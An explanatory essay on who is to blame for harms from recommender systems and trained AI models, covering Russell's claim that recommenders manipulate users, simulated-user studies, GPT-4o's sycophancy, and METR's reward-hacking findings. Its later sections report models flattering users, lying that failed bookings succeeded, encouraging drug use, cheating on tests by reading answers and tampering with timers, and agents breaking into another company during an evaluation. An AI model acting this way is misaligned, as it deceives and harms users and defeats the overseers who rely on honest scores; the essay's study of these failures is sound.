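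In *Scapegoating the Algorithm* (2025), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that many Americans blame social media for a national breakdown in trust and shared facts that is older than social media and has deeper causes. On this view, it is a mistake to blame either the recommender system or the company for that breakdown.

Techdirt's *Stop Blaming Algorithms For Misinformation And Threats To Democracy* recommends a Wired cover story in which Gideon Lewis-Kraus argues that critics should take users' demand for divisive material seriously. If people want what they get, he writes, the remedy is to persuade them to want something else, which is a job for politics. He cites a study of about 330,000 YouTube videos that he says found little support for "algorithmic radicalization".

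The number matches the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which also found that commenters moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. It therefore doesn't clearly support either side.

Williams's argument is strongest for the country as a whole, since partisan division is older than Facebook and removing ranked feeds for a few weeks or months has done little to change people's politics. The best counterargument comes from the 2023 experiment on X, which suggests that switching a feed off does not undo its influence.

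Facebook's own tests also weaken the claim that users demanded the worse material. When the company stopped counting angry reactions, users stayed just as active, though one would expect them to have missed the material if they had wanted it. What people click on depends partly on what they are shown, and staff decide how to interpret the clicks.

An argument about the state of American democracy does not answer narrower complaints, such as those about the advertising category "Jew hater", which society did not approve. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith, who collected reports from 2018 and 2019 of harms on four platforms, conclude that the harms came from combinations of software, platform design, commercial interests and user behavior, though they acknowledge that it can be tempting to "blame it" on the algorithm. For instance, a German far-right group got its hashtags onto Twitter's list of trends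 by having members post them at the same moment. The group cheated, the software counted as intended, and Twitter had decided to give suddenly popular topics a wider audience.

### Blaming the nearest person

People who insist that a human, not the algorithm, must be at fault can blame the wrong human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

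One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly when they suddenly had to fly by hand. They made the errors, but they had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude because the automation normally did it, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed.

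The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 raises the same difficulty. The car was driving itself when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, but decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does nearly all the work. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

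Software companies have many people in positions like hers, such as the few moderators who read Burmese for Facebook and the Twitter engineers who boosted Elon Musk's posts under threat of dismissal. They still have some responsibility for what they do, and how much depends on what they could have changed and whether anyone with more power would have let them.

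## The claim that recommenders learn to change their users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping artificial intelligence under human control, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system built to get clicks will learn to change its users. If he is right, a company can choose an ordinary commercial target and end up with software that manipulates its users in a way no employee thought of. Part of the blame would then shift back to the software.

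### Russell's argument

Russell writes that platforms typically design their recommenders to maximize the probability that a user clicks on what the system shows. He thinks the solution is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than just show them things they already like to click on, because the system can then feed them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system can get more clicks by making people more extreme. In his account, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case "the user's mind", to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and gives people a small part in it, "a helping hand from some humans".

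Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes the passage at greater length, including Russell's remark that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". Russell's argument doesn't require them to understand politics or people. It requires that what the system shows can change what people want, that the change leads to more clicks later, and that training gives the system credit for those clicks. Russell asserts the first two conditions in the passage and doesn't discuss the third.

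Predictability also matters less than the passage suggests. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. A click-maximizing system gains from predictable users only if they reliably click on something.

### Recommenders as evidence about AI

Writers on AI risk often cite recommenders because the harm seems to have happened already. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls them "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of what goes wrong when designers can't specify everything they want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses them as an example of "proxy gaming". In that account, systems that maximize time on a platform often select enraging and addictive content, and some users come to hold extreme beliefs.

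The same year, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI and said humanity had lost. Harari, who blames Facebook's algorithms for spreading hatred in Myanmar, made this argument with them in the New York Times.

These writers treat two claims as one, though the claims need different evidence. The modest claim is that people gave a system a badly chosen target and harm followed. The strong claim, which Russell makes, is that the system learned to manipulate users on its own because manipulation helped it reach the target. Russell also defends the modest claim. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he thinks any reward function will produce misaligned AI because nobody can list and correctly weight every goal and exception.

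Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics supports the modest claim. In their example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more expensive to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. The highest possible total is 20, with each quantity at 5. If we assume for simplicity that no quantity can fall below zero, the system instead drives revenue and engagement quality up to about 7.1 each and the other two down to zero, for a total of 14.1.

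Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimizing any fixed, incomplete target eventually makes people worse off without limit. One condition is that the neglected quantities can fall far enough. The system in this model neglects diversity because its designers left it out of the target, and it does nothing they would find ingenious. The proposed remedy is for people to keep revising the target. Facebook's staff did this, though slowly, when they cut the points for angry reactions.

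Real platforms revise their targets fairly often. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases and found a common routine, in which staff notice a problem such as clickbait, train a model on examples that people have labeled, and use it to adjust the ranking. They call this practice reactive, and warn that replacing clicks with time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also say there is only weak evidence that recommenders create filter bubbles. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, which shows that a researcher can think recommenders have bad targets without believing every claim about their effects.

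Some versions of the argument fall between the two claims. In slides for a workshop on AI safety, Franklin (2022) says that recommending a narrow selection of content makes users more alike and so more predictable. He says these changes are often unintended but favor the algorithms' owners, and that the algorithms are doing what they were designed to do, which is to make money. This is a simpler mechanism for Russell's result, because a system that keeps showing everyone the same popular items can make its users more predictable without any training that rewards it for doing so.

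### The request for evidence

In April 2021 Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted Russell's passage and asked whether anyone had evidence for it. He also posted the question, as zdgroff, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on, and would be indistinguishable from noise.

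He also distinguished preferences from information. A recommender might introduce someone to a new YouTube channel, and the person might then watch many of its videos. The system would benefit from the introduction, but the person's tastes would not have changed.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme political content and so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. This may well make them more radical and lead them to click on more of it. But the system would be responding to what they click on now, and the change in their views would be a side effect. Freitas-Groff agreed that this was simpler and said he could not work out why Russell rejected it.

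Another commenter, SamClarke, objected that the model a company deploys is the one that scored best in training. If changing users' preferences is a good way to score well, he argued, it doesn't matter whether the model's behavior counts as intentional. Reallyeli replied with a better question, which avoids the word "intention". Would training still have chosen a model that recommends extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable? Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term too.

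Ozzie Gooen, a third commenter, argued that news organizations change people's views without any recommender, so a system that sends people to them will change views as well. This is probably true and supports the modest claim. Freitas-Groff answered that a single recommendation is unlikely to keep someone watching long enough to matter, and that if the system has to recommend many videos, it should gain more from the clicks on those videos than from changing the viewer.

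### A test with two items

Reallyeli suggested offering a system two pieces of content, one likely to get a click and another less likely to get one but more polarizing for those who click. An example with numbers shows what the strong claim requires. Users click on item M with probability 0.50 both now and next time. They click on item E with probability only 0.45 now, but seeing it changes them so that the probability is 0.70 next time.

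A one-step learner, which gets credit only for the immediate response, compares 0.50 with 0.45 and picks M. A learner that counts both steps compares the totals:

M: 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00

E: 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15

It picks E. It gives up some clicks now to get more later, and it gets them by changing the user.

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The learner chooses E when 0.45 + 0.70γ > 0.50 + 0.50γ, or γ > 0.25. At γ = 0 it counts only the immediate reward, as a one-step learner does. E's advantage grows if the change in the user lasts for more than one later step.

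Freitas-Groff questions the size of the change. If seeing E raised the later probability only from 0.50 to 0.501, the learner would need 50 later steps to recover the 0.05 it gave up at the start. It would also have to detect the difference, which takes roughly two million observations of each item. A large platform has that much data, so noise alone does not rule out Russell's mechanism, and the bigger obstacle is the long wait for such a small return.

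The test works only because E loses at first. If people click on E with probability 0.55 now, the result looks different:

| Clicks on E now | Clicks on E later | One-step learner picks | Two-step learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.70 | M | E |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | E | E |

In the second row, both learners pick E and both change the user. Repeated recommendations of extreme videos therefore don't show which kind of learner a platform uses, and reallyeli's simple explanation fits that evidence as well as Russell's. To support the strong claim, researchers would have to find a system that passes over what users would click on now.

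Even that would not prove manipulation. E could be the first episode of a good drama series. Fewer people would try it than a funny clip, but those who did would want to watch the second episode. A system that recommended it would get fewer clicks now and more later, and most users would be glad of the recommendation.

### Which recommenders look ahead

The click-maximizing systems that Russell describes as typical are one-step learners if they are trained only on whether the user clicks on each item. Twitter's 2023 model was also a one-step learner, since it predicted ten reactions to the post being scored. With the example's numbers, a one-step learner would pick M.

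Some deployed systems do look further ahead. In the forum discussion, a commenter called Flodorner pointed to Facebook's notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe software that Facebook built for reinforcement learning and used to decide whether to send or drop a push notification. Facebook had previously scored notifications with a weighted sum of predicted actions, much like the formula for its feed. The engineers wrote that this missed a notification's long-term value, because some effects appear long after the decision.

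The new system estimates the total future reward of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the difference is large enough. Staff set the rewards, which count interactions and activity on Facebook, and added a penalty for every notification sent. Facebook retrained the model every day on data from people who had received its notifications. A related model for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of responses. Both replaced earlier systems and increased activity.

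YouTube's example is closer to Russell's. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that chooses among millions of videos using the reinforcement learning method REINFORCE. The talk that Roose found before he wrote about Caleb Cain was about this type of recommender. Paul Covington, the engineer who had called the choice of target "kind of a product decision", co-wrote the paper.

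The model keeps an estimate of each user's current interests and credits a video for what the user does over the next four to ten hours. A video that starts a long evening of watching can therefore get more credit than one that gets the same click but no further viewing. A window of hours is far too short to reward YouTube for turning someone into an extremist over several months, though it might reward the first steps if they led to longer viewing the same night.

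| System | What it decides | What it gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook push notifications | Send or drop | Later activity, minus a penalty for each notification |
| Notifications to Facebook page managers | Send or drop | Responses over several weeks |
| YouTube's REINFORCE model | Which videos to put forward | Clicks and viewing over 4–10 hours |

The YouTube model was also only one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before users saw them. Chen and colleagues at Google ran live experiments, but the old and new versions always used the same reward, so the results can't show what looking ahead contributed. The experiments tested other improvements, such as a correction for the bias that arises when a model learns from records of earlier models' recommendations. The best of these increased viewing time by 0.85%. In one experiment, people watched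 0.53% more videos with no significant change in viewing time, and the researchers took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". The number of videos watched is again a proxy, since people can watch more without enjoying it more.

The Facebook paper also doesn't provide enough evidence to settle the matter. Flodorner thought the system would in theory have an incentive to change users' preferences, but noted that Facebook might have done as well with a one-step method. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning adds nothing when nothing about the present helps to predict what comes next. Facebook's engineers had a tool to check for this, so they probably had reason to think that a notification affects what people do later. A system that can only send or drop messages might teach people to open the app more often, but it has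 little opportunity to change their politics.

Engineers are still working on longer horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), published in July, trains a recommender on whole sessions, each covering everything a person does in one sitting. The recommender learns from records of past sessions and cannot experiment on users during training. The designers of such systems are choosing to credit later rewards, and they can choose how much later. So if one of these systems did learn to manipulate people, the software would have found the method, but its designers would have set the horizon that rewarded it.

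### Experiments on simulated users

Since outsiders can't experiment on a platform's model, some researchers have built artificial users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing. The simulated users all start near 130 degrees. At each step a user picks one item from a list, and the user's taste then shifts slightly toward tastes the user expects will be easy to satisfy. This assumption comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users whose taste lies near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people there.

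The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. Both pulled users away from their starting tastes, but the one that looked ahead did so far more strongly and gathered nearly everyone in one place. To judge whether the change was good for users, the researchers scored the items that users picked in three ways, by the tastes that the users ended up with, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random:

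| Items judged by | One-step | Look-ahead | Look-ahead with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The look-ahead system scores highest on the first line, the only one a platform normally measures. Judged by its users' original tastes, the items they ended up with had slightly negative value. The third system also looked ahead, but it got extra reward for items that suited the other two sets of tastes, and it mostly left users' tastes as they were. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but in their table it is about 30%, which a company would not consider slight.

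The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism is coherent, but it can't show that any platform's recommender works this way. Carroll and colleagues chose the setup so that a system that looked ahead would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they warn that real settings may not have that property. They also write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell wrote the paper with three others, and it appeared three years after *Human Compatible* described the manipulation as already under way.

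CITRIS, a University of California research institute, left out these limits when it announced that the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state". The experiments used only the researchers' own recommenders and simulated users, but a casual reader could think the announcement was about real systems.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simplifies the problem further. Its simulated people either cooperate with their neighbors or cheat them, and they ask the recommender for a new neighbor only when the current one cheats. These requests count as engagement, so a rule that always recommends cheaters produces the most engagement. The same cheating that drives the requests harms the society, but Carvalho wrote this rule by hand. When he trained recommenders to maximize engagement, they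 generally, though not always, left the society worse off than recommenders trained to promote cooperation.

### Selection without a planner

The strong claim may hold even if every model on a platform is a one-step learner, because companies also choose among models. Carvalho notes that operators select recommenders to improve a metric, either by their own judgment or by reinforcement learning. When staff run an A/B test and launch the winner, they reward a model for everything its users did during the test, including what those users did after the model changed them.

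Suppose a company tests two versions of its recommender on 1,000 users each, one that shows M and a new one that happens to favor E. M gets 500 clicks in each of two weeks, while E gets 450 in the first and 700 in the second. The company would keep M if the test ended after one week, but after two weeks E is ahead by 1,150 clicks to 1,000. Nobody planned to change users, and neither model was trained to. Staff see only that the new version did better, and if they repeat this many times, the company may end up with a recommender that changes people in whatever way produces the most clicks.

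In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested an automated version of this process. They studied learners that could improve their results by changing their own inputs, such as the users whose clicks they predict. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner does not act on it.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses one point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set their learners to maximize only the current round's points, so the learners should defect, and the ordinary ones almost always did.

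The researchers then trained many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and made small random changes to their settings. With large groups, the surviving learners often cooperated. Each still optimized only for the current round, but the selection process favored those that gave up points now for more points later. A company that launches the winners of its A/B tests is doing something similar, except that a team of people does the copying instead of software.

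Even without any selection, a one-step learner using Q-learning went wrong in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and it credited the present move with points earned by the earlier one.

The same confusion could arise with E. Suppose a system records how often people click on E but not whether they have seen it before. New viewers click 45% of the time and returning ones 70%. Once more than a fifth of E's viewers are returning, its average click rate rises above 50%, and a one-step learner starts to recommend it over M.

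Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. Choosing among 20 learners made predictions more accurate but changed readers' interests faster and further. In most runs, a single type of reader eventually made up the whole audience. The extra change appeared only once predictions were more than 60% accurate. Below that, choosing among learners caused less change than ordinary training.

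The researchers emphasize that the readers change "by construction", and that their result is about how selection speeds up the change. They tried to prevent the problem by moving learners between different copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

The analogy with A/B tests has limits. A/B tests can select only from the modest number of versions that a company's engineers propose, while the software in Krueger's experiments made copies and random changes throughout training. Many tests are also too short to reward a slow change in users. Facebook's usual tests missed the long-term harm of extra notifications, and they would be just as likely to miss a slow gain from making people more extreme. Longer tests, which platforms run to catch harm, would also give more credit to a version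 that gains from changing its users, unless staff check how it achieved those gains.

Facebook's own results may contain a hint of this difficulty. Gauci and colleagues report that, in an A/B test, the new notification system performed about as well as the old one at first and then better over several days. They attribute this to the model learning from its own data, which is quite likely right. But the curve would look similar if people got used to the notifications and opened the app more often.

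### What studies of real users can show

The best recent field evidence that a feed changes opinions is the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier's team, but it doesn't fit Russell's mechanism very well. It suggests that a recommender can change its users and that the change can last after they stop using it. But the published version of X's recommender scored posts by predicted reactions to each one, and the score didn't reward making the user easier to please later. The extra posts from political activists in the algorithmic feed could explain the shift even if the system did no planning. People also didn't become more hostile to the other party, which would be the more obvious sign of extremism.

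The experiments on YouTube-like sites fit the claim even less well, because slanted recommendations hardly changed opinions there. None of these studies measured whether people became more predictable, so they test the political consequences that Russell described but not his mechanism.

Freitas-Groff proposed a way to measure whether recommenders make their users more predictable. Some people would use a recommender for a while and others would not, and then both groups would use the same neutral site. If Russell is right, the first group's choices should have become easier to predict. To find out whether the system had learned to cause this, a platform would also have to compare a look-ahead model with an otherwise identical one-step model and check whether the look-ahead model gave up clicks early on. YouTube's engineers could have done this in 2018, when they were already comparing versions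 of the same model on live traffic. The European Commission could now use its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask the largest platforms whether they have ever run such a comparison.

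## Trained models that found shortcuts themselves

Better records exist for language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models partly by reward, and several times the training has produced behavior that nobody asked for. In these cases, either the company explained what happened or researchers ran the training or the tests themselves.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

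On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it praised everything. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

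The same post describes how the company trains its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Staff choose the signals and decide how much each one counts. For the April update they added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

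OpenAI hasn't published its reward formula, but a large enough weight on thumbs-up clicks could let a flattering answer outscore a more accurate one, much as Facebook's points could rank a post that made people angry above one they liked. Unlike Facebook's points, which only reordered posts that people had written, OpenAI's reward changes the model that writes the answers.

OpenAI believes the GPT‑4o update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company published no test that removed one change at a time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

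If that explanation is right, this is a real case of a model pursuing a proxy. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks as a proxy for good answers, and training made the model more agreeable because agreeable answers got more of them. No one had specified flattery, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. But the shortcut was fairly obvious, since people like compliments, and a researcher had warned about sycophantic models in 2021.

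### The decision to launch

Training made the model flattering, but managers released it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because of the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

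Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update. The version staff called HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing a model partly because users return to it means selecting it for what they do the next day, even if its training rewarded only single answers.

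The investigation also contradicts OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the company released the model.

By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had brought in a company to track usage, and he told the Times that this was controversial among the researchers. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. This is partly true, since a chatbot that nobody returns to probably isn't much help, but the return rate also rises when a chatbot makes lonely people feel understood. Nothing in the Times article suggests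 that a manager asked for flattery to raise it.

The managers bear more of the blame for what happened after the rollback. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, were too sycophantic. The company kept it because it did not want to lose improvements in math, science and coding. It did not release a less validating model, GPT-5, until August, so people at OpenAI knowingly left a milder form of the problem in place for more than three months.

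Meanwhile, some users were having long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged their delusions or failed to protect them when they were suicidal. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show how many crises the flattery caused, because the HH version was available for only a few days and nobody knows how many of these people would have become ill anyway. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

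OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that few people still used it. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, says that officials also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two answers. The thumbs-up signal was therefore only one way users' approval shaped the model.

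Users disagreed about whom to blame for the flattery. Some of those quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought it was a by-product of training, while others thought OpenAI had designed it to keep subscribers. As far as anyone can tell, the first group is right about how it arose, though the second is right that the company cared a great deal about keeping users. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), and those records might settle the question.

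### Training on simulated users

Several months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a language model on its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and prepared 128,000 opening prompts for four situations. In these, a user talks to a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, wants help with a booking, asks whether to try something risky, or raises a political question.

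Other language models played the users, and their reactions determined each conversation's score. The researchers trained the model on the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then repeated the process with the new model. They never asked for manipulation, but within a few rounds the model was manipulating users in all four situations.

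In the booking conversations, the tool always failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of wanting it. In the therapy conversations, where some users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll shows the model advising a man with a drug addiction to take a dose to get through his working week.

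The most worrying result came when the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model gave harmful answers to the 2% and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart because each prompt included notes about the user, as a chatbot's memory feature might. When the researchers gave the trained model two prompts that differed only in the user's character traits, it gave the harmful answer to one and appropriate advice to the other.

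Averages can hide a problem like this. If 2% of users are gameable and the model harms all of them and no one else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. If OpenAI had run a general sycophancy test in April 2025, it might have caught a model that flattered everyone, but it could have missed one that flattered only the people most likely to believe it.

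The researchers also tried to fix the problem by mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training material, but this helped little. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training set worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, it stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told a user who wanted film festival tickets that watching subtitles can be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because each fix leaves the incentive in place.

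These results come from an artificial world, as the researchers acknowledge. Real booking tools usually work, unlike the simulated ones. In the conversations about risky choices, the simulated users had a good experience whenever they did the harmful thing, which the paper calls unrealistic. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made some users gameable, so the 2% share is their assumption, and the study can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. The defense is that a small number is enough, and the harm didn't fade as the researchers reduced the share of gameable users toward 2%.

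The experiment also differs from what Russell described. The model found weaknesses that users already had, and was not rewarded for changing anyone over months. Its training covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. So the study shows that training can lead a model to get a thumbs-up through harmful behavior, but it doesn't show a system gradually changing its users.

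Some later and parallel work involves real people or real products. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that ordinary training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few malicious users who can only rate answers can push false information into a model's responses. The fault there lies largely with those users, as it did when users got Microsoft's Tay to repeat racist posts, but a company still decides whether to train on its users' ratings.

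The oddest example is harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, retells OpenAI's account of how its models came to fixate on goblins. OpenAI was using a reward model (software that scores answers during training) that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning mischievous creatures. Models trained with it mentioned such creatures more often, which probably no manager wanted, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models.

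### Agents that cheat on tests

The record is even more detailed for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, found many examples when it tested OpenAI's o3 model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to check the result against. o3's program found that answer and returned it, and also interfered with the timing so that it seemed almost infinitely fast.

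METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on its main set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one of these tasks. The model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. METR thinks this may have made flaws in the scoring easier to exploit and led the model to generate the idea of exploiting them, though the research tasks were also harder.

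Earlier programs couldn't know what their makers meant. One trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of boats or races. That old excuse for such behavior doesn't work for o3, at least on some tasks. When METR showed o3 a cheating plan it had just produced and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it consistently answered "yes", and an answer given afterward can't establish what led to the plan.

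METR then changed the instructions on one task and ran each version 20 times. With the original wording, o3 proposed to cheat in 16 runs. When the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, it proposed to cheat in 19, according to MIRI's reprint of the results. That difference is too small to show that the request made things worse, but it is fair to conclude that it didn't help. When the prompt presented the task as real scientific research, o3 still cheated in 14 runs.

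Human testers who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated as the models do. A few used simpler methods, such as starting the clock late. An independent check, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, compared five models on tasks adapted from METR and elsewhere, and o3 cheated by far the most.

METR's scores weren't used to train o3, so the model gained nothing by cheating on the tests. METR infers that o3 must have learned to cheat earlier, in training where similar shortcuts earned a reward. This is very plausible, because training by reward reinforces whatever scores well, but only OpenAI can examine that training.

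In June 2026, the problem became serious enough to spoil a measurement. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

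| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The same runs support an estimate of less than two working days if cheating counts as failure, or nearly seven working weeks if it counts as success. METR considers none of the figures robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures skill at finding flaws in tests. METR also says its prompts and task wording probably affect how often a model cheats.

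METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The findings are embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not use its approval power to hide the main problem.

Cheating can also do damage outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

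### What people still decided

Nobody told o3 to look up the answer, but people had built a test in which it could, and had shown it the scoring program. OpenAI chose the rewards that probably taught it the habit. Saying "the model did it" leaves out these decisions, as "the algorithm did it" does. The cheating still isn't the fault of METR's testers, who had tried to make the tasks robust and had checked the instructions on people first.

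Developers have known about the problem since at least 2025, and METR's newest results show that they haven't solved it. The comparison with Facebook is only partly fair, because Facebook could stop rewarding anger by changing one number, and did, while no one has found a number like that for reward hacking. METR warns that penalizing detected cheating during training also rewards cheating that the detector misses, and OpenAI has found that it sometimes has that effect. METR prefers to fix flaws in the scoring whenever someone finds them, which takes more work because people have to look for them.

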